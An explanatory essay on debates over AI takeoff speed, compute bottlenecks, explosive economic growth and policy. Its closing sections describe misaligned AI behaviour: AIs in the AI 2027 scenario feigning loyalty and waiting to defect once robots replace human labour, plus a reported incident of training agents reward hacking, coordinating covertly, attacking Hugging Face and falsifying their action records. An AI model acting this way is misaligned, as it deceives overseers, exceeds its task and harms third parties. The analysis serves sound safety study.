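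Whitfill and Wu say it isn't obvious which version is right, and both have serious problems. They had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year, based on a single news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier-sized experiments constant. It also means that the second regression uses training compute to explain a ratio whose numerator they calculated from training compute, so its very close fit is no evidence that the model is right.

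The first result is also uncertain because it depends on how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of about 0.1. They call this qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1. Taken at face value, it implies a ρ of −0.12, which is within Davidson's range, and a ceiling of around 300x if s = 0.5. The estimate is also consistent with a σ slightly above 1, which would mean there is no ceiling.

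Davidson has a good historical argument against the frontier-experiment version. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen considerably over the past decade. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he says it didn't. But his argument assumes that algorithmic progress and growing compute can be measured separately.

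### Were the past gains really algorithmic?

In a 2024 paper, Anson Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues estimated that better algorithms had made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify the improvements responsible. They replaced the components of a small modern transformer one at a time with older versions and measured how much more compute it needed to predict text equally accurately. Most replacements increased the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Because the improvements overlapped, their combined gain over an LSTM, the kind of network that transformers replaced, was only 7.9 times, compared with 21.7 times when the separate gains were multiplied.

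At small scale, Gundlach and colleagues could explain an efficiency gain of less than 100 times, even after allowing for improvements they didn't test. They attribute much of the rest to improvements whose benefits increase as training runs grow. In their experiments, the transformer was 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of accuracy and 29 times as efficient at a higher level, which takes more compute to reach. Extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets, they accounted for a total gain of 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two changes: the switch from LSTMs to transformers, and the switch to the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and data.

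On this account, part of what looked like a steady stream of discoveries was a few discoveries that helped more each year as companies bought more chips. This fits Besiroglu's suspicion that progress in algorithms depended on compute. It also offers an answer to Davidson, since measured progress might have kept its pace despite fewer near-frontier experiments because the models kept getting bigger.

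It also affects the estimates of r, the returns to research effort. A 22,000-fold gain over 11 years is about 2.5-fold a year, while a 100-fold gain is about 1.5-fold. The second rate is less than half the first in logarithmic terms, so an r calculated from it would be too. AI 2027's estimates of human research time have a similar problem. They assume fixed hardware but are based partly on the past decade, when compute grew enormously.

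The extrapolation is very long, however. The largest models that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the large models of 2023, and the study covers only the initial training on text. Slow progress at small scale is also hard to reconcile with a result from Cunningham and colleagues. They report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model that is tiny by present standards, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year for a fixed target. The two findings could both be true, because GPT-2 was still much larger than the models in Gundlach's experiments and the periods differ.

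Gundlach's two big discoveries also provide conflicting evidence about whether small experiments are enough. The transformer's advantage, and its tendency to grow with scale, showed up in models with a few million parameters, so a laboratory full of AIs with very little compute could have found it. But the Chinchilla rule corrected a mistake that researchers had made partly because they extrapolated from experiments that were too small. Their advice became more wasteful as models grew. AIs confined to small experiments might make the same kind of error, although careful ones would make it less often.

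A company that stopped buying chips would still have far more compute than researchers had in 2017. If important discoveries are worth more at larger scale, a new architecture as good as the transformer would bring a much larger immediate gain than the transformer did then. Gundlach's results suggest that the gains would stop after that until someone made another discovery. If so, a software-only explosion would depend heavily on how often AIs could come up with ideas of that quality.

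### What the newest models leave open

More recent theory hasn't resolved the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), released in October, models how AIs take over research tasks from people and treats those tasks as complements. It explicitly excludes the possibility that a shortage of compute for experiments or training prevents an explosion, and leaves a full account of compute's roles to future research.

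Cunningham, Whitfill, Wu and their colleagues include experiment compute in their model of the feedback loop, and separate it from the compute needed to run the AI researchers and to train their successors. An AI company with a fixed stock of chips has to divide it among all three, so running more AI researchers leaves less for experiments. Lack of compute could therefore slow the loop even if small experiments are good enough.

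They ask AI companies to publish how much of their research spending goes to staff, data, experiments and running AIs for research. Those figures would give a direct estimate of s, and several years of them would replace the assumption about research compute that Whitfill and Wu had to make. The figures wouldn't show what ρ is over the range that matters, because no company has yet had hundreds of times more research labour than its compute was meant to support. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure how well labour and compute replace each other, which would be at least a small version of the experiment Erdil said nobody had run.

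## Does fast growth start in AI laboratories or in the whole economy?

A shortage of chips holds back AI research only until someone builds more, and both pairs expected AI to eventually help build them. They also agreed that AI could make the economy grow many times faster than it does now. Kokotajlo and Alexander expected research inside a few companies to produce superintelligence first, followed by about a year of rapid industrial building. Erdil and Besiroglu expected AI to spread through the economy job by job, with the extra growth paying for the chips, power and data that would make AI better.

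In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander distinguished bottlenecks that slow AI progress, such as a lack of compute, from those that stop AI from changing the economy, such as regulation and the time it takes to build a factory. If both are serious, AI gets a little smarter, automates a little more of the economy (including chip factories), gets smarter again, and takes decades to transform the world. He said AI 2027 disputes the bottlenecks on AI progress.

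### A horsepower explosion

Besiroglu told Patel that talking about an "intelligence explosion" is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Machines provided far more physical power, but farming, transport, law and finance also changed, and people moved to the cities. He likewise expected very smart AI to be one part of a broader change.

Patel replied that the big difference between 1750 and today is technology, such as cameras and rockets. He asked why AIs wouldn't just invent whatever people would have invented by 2050. Besiroglu said that invention and production happen together. Manufacturers arrived at the 2025 solar panel by building panels and learning from the results, while other industries supplied better materials. Nobody had a sketch of it in 2005.

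Erdil's example was the light bulb. The idea is simple, since anything glows if it gets hot enough, but Edison spent a long time testing filaments to find one that lasted and didn't waste too much energy as heat. Even then, he had few possible customers, because American homes in 1880 had no electricity, so he had to build power stations and run lines to the houses. Besiroglu added that inventors need a large enough market to recover the cost of their experiments, so a bigger economy makes more inventions worth pursuing.

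These examples show that a good idea usually needs a lot of support before it changes anything. They are weaker evidence about speed, because people did all the work. We can't infer from the history of solar panels how many panels a superintelligence would have to build. Kokotajlo accepted that superintelligences would have to learn by doing, but he thought they would need less of it to learn the same amount. Alexander suggested that if engineers now do half their development by simulation and half by testing, AIs might do 90% by simulation.

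### What changes when labour can grow

Erdil summed up his view of the economy with two elasticities, each the percentage by which output rises when one input rises by 1%. He put them at about 0.6 for labour and 0.3 for capital, meaning machines, buildings and other equipment. At those values, doubling capital alone raises output by 23% (2^0.3 ≈ 1.23), doubling labour alone raises it by 52% (2^0.6 ≈ 1.52), and doubling both raises it by 87% (2^0.9 ≈ 1.87).

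Investment can increase an economy's capital but not its number of people. If the workforce is fixed and technology stays the same, capital has to grow by about 140% in a year to raise output by 30%. If AIs can do people's jobs, investment can increase labour as well, and capital and labour each need to grow by only about 34% for the same rise in output.

Patel asked whether China's growth over the last 50 years was the same thing. Erdil said China had accumulated capital and adopted new technology on a huge scale, but its labour force hadn't grown nearly as much as an AI workforce could. He still thought China in the late 1990s and 2000s gave a fair idea of what very fast growth looks like, though he was forecasting even faster growth. An economy growing at 10% a year doubles in about seven years, while one growing at 30% doubles in under three and is almost 14 times as large after a decade.

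*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines the 30% threshold more strictly. World output has to exceed its highest level in any earlier year by 30%, so a recovery from a disaster doesn't count. The paper also explains how such growth could continue. If the elasticities of output with respect to labour and capital add up to 0.9, doubling both less than doubles output, so reinvestment alone would bring slower and slower growth. But a larger economy can do more research. For the US economy, the paper uses returns to research effort of about 0.32, which means that doubling research eventually raises productivity by about 25%. Adding 0.32 to 0.9 gives 1.22, so doubling labour, capital and research multiplies output by about 2.3. Each round of reinvestment then yields more than the one before, and growth accelerates.

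Without AI workers, the same sum is 0.3 plus 0.32, or 0.62. Doubling capital and research then raises output by only 54%, and growth fades unless the population grows.

Both pairs rely on the idea that the size of the human population has limited growth. For most of history, better technology fed more people, who came up with more ideas, and growth gradually sped up. The loop weakened once richer societies started having fewer children. Erdil and Besiroglu think this explains why world growth stopped accelerating in the mid-twentieth century, and why long-run growth has rarely been much above 3% a year. Alexander gave Patel a similar history when he defended the idea of an intelligence explosion. In his version, AIs restart the loop by doing research, while in Erdil's they restart it by doing every kind of work.

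The shared history could be wrong. Data on growth in the distant past are poor, and some economists think institutions matter more than population. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge both problems and call the theory moderately strong evidence for explosive growth.

They also try to show that AI workers could multiply quickly even if technology stopped improving. Besiroglu told Patel that an H100 chip costs around $30,000 and performs roughly as many operations per second as a human brain. If it ran software as good as the brain's, he said, it could earn an American wage of $50,000 to $100,000 a year and pay for itself in four to seven months. He thought the economy could double about once a year.

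The 2023 paper is more cautious. It puts the cost of the computing hardware for one AI worker at about $15,000, and calculates that an economy saving 20% of its output could then grow by 30% a year. The condition is

cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × (savings rate)^(10/7)

If AI workers cost ten times as much, the economy would have to save all of its output. So the result depends on AI software being about as efficient as the brain, or on chips becoming much cheaper. Erdil later put AI companies' earnings at about $10,000 a year for each H100's worth of compute. At that rate, a company would take three years to earn back the price of a chip, not counting electricity and buildings.

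### Research or ordinary work?

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Erdil and his colleague Matthew Barnett argue that fast growth will start across the whole economy. They think research contributes less to growth than people assume, and that most of AI's value will come from doing ordinary jobs. They call this a "general automation explosion". The heads of the leading AI companies, by contrast, tend to describe AI's benefits as scientific discoveries.

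They start with American labour productivity, which grew about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. In official statistics, private research accounts for 0.2 percentage points of that. Another study suggests that public research adds about as much, which brings the total to 0.4 points, or roughly a fifth of the growth. About half of the growth came from giving workers more capital. Better management, learning by doing and the spread of existing knowledge account for much of the rest.

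Erdil and Barnett estimate that output is about five times as elastic to labour in general as to research, and that the country spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. They conclude that automating the work the country spends most on would create the most value.

That conclusion is right for the total, but by their numbers an additional worker does more good in research than in the average job. If increasing all labour by 1% does five times as much good as increasing research labour by 1%, and costs 20 times as much, then a dollar spent on research labour does four times as much good as a dollar spent on labour in general. The true ratio is probably lower, because research also needs equipment and its benefits take years to arrive. Still, while AI workers are scarce, society would gain a lot by putting them into research. Erdil and Barnett have a better argument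 about what companies will do. Most of the benefit of research goes to people outside the company that paid for it, so companies will tend to use AI where they can keep the revenue.

They also doubt that AI could automate science before most other work. They judged that only six of 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job need nothing but abstract reasoning, and that only one of the five most important tasks does. The others involve handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples, running equipment or planning long projects. They argue that an AI that could do all of this would already have replaced people in many more routine jobs.

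This is persuasive about medicine but much less so about AI research, which people do almost entirely on computers. AI 2027 needs AIs to automate only that one kind of research at the start. For AI research, Erdil and Barnett depend mostly on the claim that experiments would run short. (So far AIs have done better at OpenAI's research tasks than at the legal work in GDPx, which doesn't fit the predicted order, but the tests are too different for a proper comparison.)

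The order matters politically as well as economically. If ordinary jobs go first, Erdil and Barnett expect several waves of job losses from automation to change public opinion years before AI transforms science. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the claim that ordinary jobs go first as important if true, because many people expect an intelligence explosion to come before an industrial one. In the AI 2027 scenario, most of the public would see little change until the research was largely over.

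### About a year to a robot economy

In AI 2027, superintelligence arrives while the rest of the economy still looks fairly normal. Kokotajlo told Patel that in some earlier scenarios, an AI emailed a laboratory and started building nanotechnology at once. The AIs in AI 2027 instead need a lot of practical experience. The US government deploys them to stay ahead of China. Existing factories and military suppliers take orders from them, build what they design and report how it performed.

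He thought this could take about a year, but possibly several years or less than one. There would be around a million AIs, about as many as the world's most productive researchers, each thinking 50 or 100 times as fast as a person. He said the most important factor was that they would learn more from each experiment than the best human would.

Alexander explained the estimate that factories would be producing a million robots a month a year after the superintelligences start trying to obtain them. He thought Tesla made about a quarter as many cars. OpenAI was already worth more than every American car company except Tesla, so an AI company could buy their factories. The remaining question was how long it would take to convert them to make robots.

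The fastest conversion the team could find was in the Second World War, when American car companies switched to making bombers. It took about three years from the decision until factories were producing a bomber an hour. Alexander described the process as a comedy of errors. He thought superintelligences could avoid the mistakes and handle the logistics better, with a government removing obstacles, and finish three times as fast, in about one year.

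Patel objected that a bomber was much simpler than a humanoid robot. Alexander answered that the factories of the 1940s were also much simpler. Neither mentioned the difference in quantity. A bomber an hour is about 730 a month, so a million robots a month would be roughly 1,400 times as many machines. A robot is far smaller than a bomber, and carmakers already work at much larger volumes than aircraft makers did. But the wartime case is evidence about how long it takes to convert a factory, while the figure of a million a month and the threefold speed-up come from the team's judgement.

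Patel's deeper objection was that one technology depends on many others. He argued that if curing cancer requires simulating a cell, which takes an enormous amount of computing, a million superintelligences in the 1960s would first have had to invent modern chips and everything needed to make them. Alexander replied that there is probably more than one way to cure cancer, and AIs would look for the one with the fewest obstacles. He also pointed to China's rise after Deng Xiaoping and to SpaceX, which moved faster than NASA with fewer resources. He imagined a separate copy of a superintelligence working full-time on each part in a rocket's supply chain.

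Patel thought both examples supported his side. China had been able to copy Western technology, while superintelligences would have nobody to copy. SpaceX had needed two decades of failed experiments, even though rockets were an old technology.

Kokotajlo then narrowed the question to when robots and automated factories could keep going without people, because misaligned AIs would then have much less reason to cooperate. His argument didn't depend on nanobots or cancer cures arriving within a year. He asked Patel to assume that an army of superintelligences existed in early 2028 and that the president wanted to deploy them everywhere. Patel warned that he hadn't worked through the numbers, then guessed "maybe 2040". His answer is therefore an estimate of how long it would take to build the robots and factories, not of when superintelligence would arrive.

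Kokotajlo replied, "Ten years, basically, instead of one year," rounding down from 12. He thought the two of them agreed on how it would happen. They tried to compare it with modern people travelling back to ancient Rome to start an Industrial Revolution. Without such help, it took about 2,000 years, and Kokotajlo asked whether the travellers could do it in 200, or in 20. Nobody had a way to answer. Alexander later put the chance of events moving as fast as the scenario at only about 20%, and said the speed was Kokotajlo's estimate rather than his own.

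### Shenzhen in the desert

AI 2027 deals with regulation partly by moving production to special economic zones. Alexander told Patel that the AIs ask for these zones, where governments waive most of the rules. The zones might be in deserts or other places where few people live, with human workers bused in. He compared them to a remote wartime bomber plant whose builders put up workers' housing at the same time as the factory.

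Patel put the idea to the second pair, suggesting that instead of improving the whole economy, AIs could go into the desert and build a Shenzhen of robot factories that make more robot factories. Erdil said this was much more plausible than a software-only singularity, because hardware would be growing along with software. But he didn't think a single city would be enough, because chipmaking needs materials and equipment from all over the world. The AIs would have to duplicate a large part of that supply chain or keep trading with it.

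They would also cut themselves off from data. Language models learned from text that billions of people had produced over about 30 years. Erdil thought the cheapest way to gather data on new skills would be to use AIs widely in real jobs, much as ChatGPT users provide data when they choose which of two answers they prefer. AI might be able to keep improving itself in an economy much smaller than the world's, but companies had no reason to choose a smaller economy if a broader one worked better.

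The two positions partly overlap. Alexander also said that useful discoveries come from unexpected places, and that the superintelligences would spread through the whole economy once they had solved their most urgent problems. Erdil thought the fastest growth might begin in a small part of the world, as the Industrial Revolution did, and he expected that area's borders to follow regulation. The remaining disagreement is about timing. In AI 2027 the AIs are already superintelligent when they start building, while in Erdil's account building helps make them capable.

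### Would the slowest parts of the economy hold back the rest?

Erdil's emphasis on complementary inputs seems open to an objection from Tyler Cowen, an economist who had also appeared on Patel's podcast. Cowen expects Baumol effects, meaning that when one industry becomes much more productive, its products get cheaper and it makes up less of the economy, so overall growth depends increasingly on the industries that haven't improved.

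Besiroglu told Patel he agreed with this, but that without numbers it couldn't rule out explosive growth. Erdil said a sceptic would have to specify which tasks AI can't do, what share of output they make up, and how badly a shortage of them would limit everything else. He also said sceptics forget that if AIs take over remote work first, software engineers can move into physical jobs, where wages will have risen.

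Suppose a product requires equal amounts of two tasks, and neither can replace the other. If AIs take over one task, the people who did it can move to the other, and output can double. With weaker bottlenecks, the gain is larger. The constant-elasticity formula for AI research also applies to the tasks in an economy. If AIs do a share f of the tasks and can supply unlimited amounts of that work, the economy's effective labour grows by a factor of (1 − f)^(1/ρ − 1). If the displaced workers leave the labour force instead, the exponent is 1/ρ.

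| Share of tasks AIs do | Workers move, ρ = −0.65 | Workers leave, ρ = −0.65 | Workers move, tasks can't replace each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5x | 1.7x | 1.4x |
| 50% | 5.8x | 2.9x | 2x |
| 70% | 21x | 6.4x | 3.3x |
| 90% | About 345x | About 35x | 10x |

The table supports Erdil's claim that partial automation could greatly increase output, but it doesn't show how quickly, and explosive growth depends on speed. In the bottom-left case, AI would have to supply hundreds of times as much labour as there is today, and building that capacity would take a long time. In the most pessimistic column, automating half of all tasks doubles effective labour, which raises output by 52% with Erdil's elasticity of 0.6 if capital stays the same. This adds about 4% a year if it happens over ten years, or 23% a year if it happens over two. Slow automation would therefore be enough to prevent growth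 of 30% a year, even if Baumol effects aren't permanent.

The value of −0.65 comes from GATE, a model of AI and the world economy that Epoch AI released in March 2025. In the model, investment in chips and research produces more compute, more compute lets AI do more tasks, and automation raises output, part of which pays for further investment. Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed the model, identified its key mechanism as AI turning labour into something an economy can accumulate.

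In the model Epoch AI announced in *GATE* (2025), growth during automation is 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) reported that annual growth can exceed 20% once AI has automated 30% of tasks, and passes 30% at some point between 50% and 70% automation. They then assumed that AI companies captured only part of the value of their research, investors weren't sure that full automation was possible, and displaced workers couldn't change jobs. With all three constraints, growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks.

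The model's short-term predictions are much less credible. It predicts 23% growth for 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. It also predicts that the world would invest $25 trillion in AI in 2025, 50 times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate project. They take the gap partly as a sign that the world is investing too little, but it is at least as good a reason to think the model omits something investors can see. Potlogea and Ho don't rule that out, and advise against confidence in either direction.

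The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), lists several omissions from its model. The model has no robots, so AI can do physical tasks as soon as it has enough compute. It doesn't include the data AI needs, or competition between companies. But it also leaves out all technological progress outside AI, and including that would make growth faster. *On Not Feeling the AGI* objects most to the absence of legal, regulatory and social obstacles, because these would largely determine what happens if there is no sudden takeoff.

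GATE can't settle which pair has the order right either, because it assumes that AI progress and economic growth go together, as Erdil and Besiroglu believe, and then calculates how fast both could happen. Potlogea and Ho note that a software intelligence explosion is practically impossible in the model, since software could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew by more than 1,000%.

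Cowen's objection also raises a problem for Erdil's own reasoning. Erdil asked economists to quantify their bottlenecks, but he and Barnett admit that they know of no good estimate for the bottleneck in AI research. He does have a principled reason to expect a bottleneck there and not in the wider economy. Every important input to the economy can grow once AI supplies the labour, whereas a software-only explosion holds chips fixed by definition. But this doesn't show how soon the fixed supply of chips would limit AI research.

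Patel also raised what he called O-ring activities, after the faulty seal that destroyed the Challenger space shuttle. In this model, output is the product of many inputs, so if one input fails, the whole output is lost. Besiroglu found it funny that people cite this against explosive growth, because multiplying inputs is a fairly optimistic assumption. If one input stays fixed, output can still rise without limit as the others grow. Patel said people in an organisation designed by AIs might contribute nothing, or less than nothing, which would make the product zero. Besiroglu asked why such an organisation would keep them.

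### Regulation and slow adoption

Erdil thought regulation was the best argument against explosive growth. Governments have prevented human cloning, and he thought it reasonable to give effective worldwide limits on AI a 10% to 20% chance. But cloning was worth much less than AI and broke stronger taboos. He thought people expect too much from regulation because they remember housing, nuclear power and supersonic flight, none of which could have doubled the size of the economy. In his view, some countries would allow more automation and grow faster, and others would copy them.

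Alexander gave Patel a similar answer in the first interview. He thought Cowen's bottlenecks might well keep AI geniuses in their data centre if there were no arms race. But he expected China to develop superintelligence at about the same time as the US, and each government to fear falling behind. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the American government deploys its AIs widely for that reason. Both forecasts therefore depend on rivalry between countries to overcome regulation. An agreement between the US and China to slow deployment would weaken both, although Erdil and Besiroglu's forecast spans decades, which leaves more time for such an agreement to break down.

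On adoption, Erdil argued that companies already know how to take on new workers, who need perhaps six months to become productive even in a difficult job. AI has spread more slowly because companies have to reorganise their work around it, and an AI that could fill a job as a new employee does would remove much of that problem. This argument is reasonable for the period after AI can replace people completely, which Erdil didn't expect until about 2045. But in his own account, AI spreads through the economy and funds its own improvement long before then, so slow adoption during those 20 years would delay the growth he was counting on.

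Erdil and Besiroglu's overall forecast allows for these doubts, since their 2023 paper put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* attributes the gap between optimistic and sceptical forecasts to disagreement over questions that evidence could answer, including whether AI's uneven abilities are temporary and how much institutions will slow AI down.

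In autumn 2026, David Roodman and Lynette Bye reported that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year, faster than the price of any other transformative technology. A few days later, in October, Jason Li and Bye wrote for Epoch AI that the computing capacity being added could support more AI agents than the US has workers. If each agent could replace an average worker, the agents would at least double the American labour force and, by Erdil's elasticity, raise output by at least 52%. Li and Bye ask in their title whether there is work for these agents. An agent that can do only part of a job adds much less than a worker and needs someone to do the rest.

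## Why did the two pairs differ on risk and policy?

If AI advances fastest inside a few companies, a few people and the AIs they train may decide what happens to everyone else, whereas millions of firms and customers have a say if it advances through the whole economy. Besiroglu told Patel that this difference affected how much influence each side thought anyone could have. In a concentrated takeoff, one laboratory's peculiar choices could have very long-lasting effects. He expected many organisations to bring about the change, mostly under ordinary economic pressure.

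### The choice in mid-2027

Kokotajlo told Patel that the turning point of AI 2027 comes in mid-2027, when AIs have taken over OpenBrain's research. The company finds signs that the AIs are misaligned, meaning they have goals their developers didn't intend. Lie detectors keep going off, but these could be false alarms. In one ending, the company goes back to an earlier, less capable model that is easier to control. It builds up again using methods that keep the AIs' written reasoning honest, so that people can spot problems. This takes a couple of months longer. In the other ending, the company applies a shallow patch that makes the warning signs go away, and the AIs become superintelligent while pretending to be loyal. In both endings, the US and China race to industrialise in 2028.

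Alexander explained how such goals could develop. Companies reward AI agents for finishing tasks quickly and successfully, and cheating often helps. For perhaps a tenth or a hundredth of the training, they also punish lying and cheating. The result could resemble a start-up founder who obeys regulations to stay out of jail but mainly wants the company to succeed. As the AI gets smarter, it works out that it only has to look honest while people are watching. Greater intelligence doesn't fix this kind of failure. If the people rating an AI's answers reward citations without checking them, they train it to invent sources. Kokotajlo said the team was very uncertain about which goals would emerge and had picked one of several hypotheses for the story.

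Patel thought a conspiracy among so many AIs would fail because one of them would slip up. Kokotajlo replied that they do slip up in the scenario, but the company has no conclusive proof and a rival is close behind. Alexander added that people explain away each sign as it appears, even though ten years earlier they would have said that an AI lying to them was a reason to worry. Patel answered that some of the old fears had also disappeared, such as the fear that an AI would disastrously misunderstand a simple request. Both guests found this encouraging. Kokotajlo had once expected AGI to come from agents that learned to win games and only later learned English, which he thought would have been much more dangerous.

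Kokotajlo put the chance of disaster at 70% and Alexander put it at about 20%. Kokotajlo's figure is high partly because he thinks several things have to go right. The leading American company has to slow down enough to make its AIs safe, but not so much that China overtakes it, and then the powerful people involved have to agree to share power. He didn't say how he arrived at 70%, but three independent steps with a two-in-three chance each would all succeed about 30% of the time. Calculations like this can exaggerate the danger, since a government that handles one step well will probably do better at the next. Alexander wasn't convinced that the mixed training would fail, and he thought AIs might help solve the problem before people lost control of them. The 80% he gave to other outcomes includes dictatorships and oligarchies.

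### When AIs no longer need people

Kokotajlo thinks the critical date is when the robot economy can do without people, which in the scenario is about a year after superintelligence. Until then, he told Patel, misaligned AIs would lose by starting a war, because they need people to look after their computers. After that, they can be more openly disloyal.

If he is right, an AI's good behaviour before that date is weak evidence of loyalty, because a patient AI with other goals would behave the same way. The race with China would also be more dangerous, because each government would be building the robots that remove the AIs' main reason to cooperate.

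### Who should control the laboratories?

In the scenario, OpenBrain alarms the president with demonstrations in early 2027 to get his help in cutting regulation and holding back competitors. The White House could threaten to take over the company, and the company could threaten a fight in court and in public. They settle on a committee, with members from both sides, that votes on questions such as which goals to give the superintelligences. Congress and the courts know little about this. Kokotajlo told Patel that he thought the alliance was bad and that the story was a prediction, not a recommendation.

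Patel suspected that people who worry about AI safety would come to regret supporting nationalisation, just as some of them had recognised the danger of Covid early but later decided they had been wrong to call for lockdowns. He thought national security officials would care more about beating China than about keeping AIs' reasoning readable, and that China would be more likely to race if it saw the US doing so. Alexander saw little difference between an autocratic agency and an autocratic corporation, so his view of nationalisation depended on who was in charge. Kokotajlo had opposed nationalisation three years earlier but now leaned towards it, without much confidence. He no longer believed that the leading company would use its lead to make its AIs safe.

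He summed up the problem as "the government lacks the expertise and the companies lack the right incentives". Patel gave an example of how regulation could backfire. If a regulator fined companies whenever an AI said it wanted to take over, the companies would train their AIs not to say it. OpenAI had recently found that a model punished for writing about cheating in its reasoning would still cheat without mentioning it.

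The policies Alexander and Kokotajlo did favour were mostly about transparency:

- legal protection for whistleblowers;
- published safety cases, in which a company argues that its AI is safe (Alexander suspected that companies would write a special version for the public);
- public announcements when AIs take over a company's research;
- a published specification of how each AI should behave, with an independent check on anything the company removes from it.

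Kokotajlo used to favour secrecy so that a responsible company could keep its lead. He now wanted 100 to 500 alignment experts in different organisations to work on the problem together, rather than ten inside whichever company was ahead.

Erdil also expected something of an arms race, but he doubted that a year's lead would be enough for either country to risk a war. The missiles China had in 1990 might still be a strong deterrent today. If so, slowing down for a few months would do less harm than the company in AI 2027 fears.

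### AIs inside markets and laws

Erdil told Patel that AIs would start as a small part of the workforce and come to do most of the work, within existing laws and norms. By then they would be earning almost all the income, so seizing what people had left would gain them little and would damage rules that helped them coordinate. He accepted that AIs would be far more powerful than people, but he said this didn't determine what they would do, pointing out that the US could easily invade Guatemala but doesn't.

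Patel replied that the East India Company could have kept trading with the Mughals, but it took over instead. Erdil then questioned whether AIs would act as a group any more than young people do. Patel answered with an example Kokotajlo had given in the first interview. Hernán Cortés interrupted his conquest of Mexico to fight a Spanish force sent to arrest him, and the Spanish still conquered the country. Patel added that copies of the same AI would find it easier to deal with each other than with people.

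Erdil's argument works best for AIs that want wealth. An AI that expects people to shut it down or change its goals would gain more than the last few per cent of world income by taking control. The East India Company is also a good counterexample, because it traded within Indian markets before it conquered territory. But its conquests took many decades, and in Erdil's forecast people would have a similarly long time to notice that they were losing control.

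Besiroglu said that people who worry about AI have a naive idea of what causes conflict. According to research on war, incompatible goals aren't enough to start one. War is wasteful, so both sides do better by negotiating unless, for instance, they misjudge each other's strength or treat a piece of land as sacred and won't trade it for anything.

Patel answered that people could lose control without a war. He gave the example of Qing China, which may have done better by accepting British terms than by fighting on, but would have been better off if the British had never come. Besiroglu thought a peaceful shift of power was much less worrying, since people might become far richer. Erdil doubted that biological humans would still be making every important decision in a million years even without AI. By this point they were disagreeing about values, since Besiroglu might accept an outcome that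 Patel would count as a takeover.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Erdil said the biggest argument against a takeover was probably how AIs already behaved. He asked Patel, "Can you imagine them doing that?" Patel pointed to reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. In the OpenAI research he had in mind, models given a coding problem wrote in their reasoning that they should hack it. Erdil compared them to students who find the answer key on the back of the test.

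In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI went much further than that. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents exercises from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and meant to keep the agents apart. Some exercises were accidentally impossible. While looking for ways to cheat, agents discovered they could leave each other messages in a store of software packages. About 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

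Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret code that counted as the answer to any exercise. But they believed an automated scorer would also check whether they had found the code in the intended way, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so the code alone would have been enough. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers (the processes that serve its datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories.

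METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board joined the attack, although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own exercise, because the results would help the others. At least 20% of those studied were interested in falsifying the records of their actions, and about 7% managed it in small tests. So separate agents acted as a group without anyone telling them to, which Erdil had thought doubtful. The attack also rested on a false belief about the scorer, which fits Besiroglu's claim that conflict takes more than bad goals. But this isn't reassuring, because AIs will often be wrong about something.

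Alexander discussed the attack in *The Hugging Face Incident*, published on Astral Codex Ten before METR's findings came out. He saw it as a textbook case of what AI 2027 had predicted, that training agents to complete tasks would make them pursue success in ways nobody intended. Reece (2026) quotes a passage from OpenAI's report that supports this. The agents rarely gave up on impossible tasks, and some took greater risks as they reasoned for longer. The agents that sacrificed their own scores match the prediction less well.

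The evidence for a takeover is much weaker. METR found that when agents reasoned about falsifying records, they were trying to fool the scorer, not people. Neither report suggests that they were trying to gain lasting power. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it says that the model mainly responsible was a research prototype it never intended to release. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander called the incident a case of a misaligned AI going rogue. But he also cited Samuel Hammond, who writes on AI policy and distinguishes an AI that merely misbehaves, as these agents did, from a true rogue AI, which has escaped its servers and is evading human control. According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, some of the agents behaved well, although Anthropic and Meta later said that some of their AI systems had also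 gone rogue.

METR had wanted such investigations to cover whether agents would do something worse and which training had caused the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR thought a full inquiry could take weeks or months. This investigation involved six days at OpenAI and covered neither question.

The attack seriously weakens Erdil's argument from present behaviour but barely affects his argument about incentives. The agents had no income, property or reputation to lose by breaking the rules, whereas he was describing AIs with a large stake in the economy.

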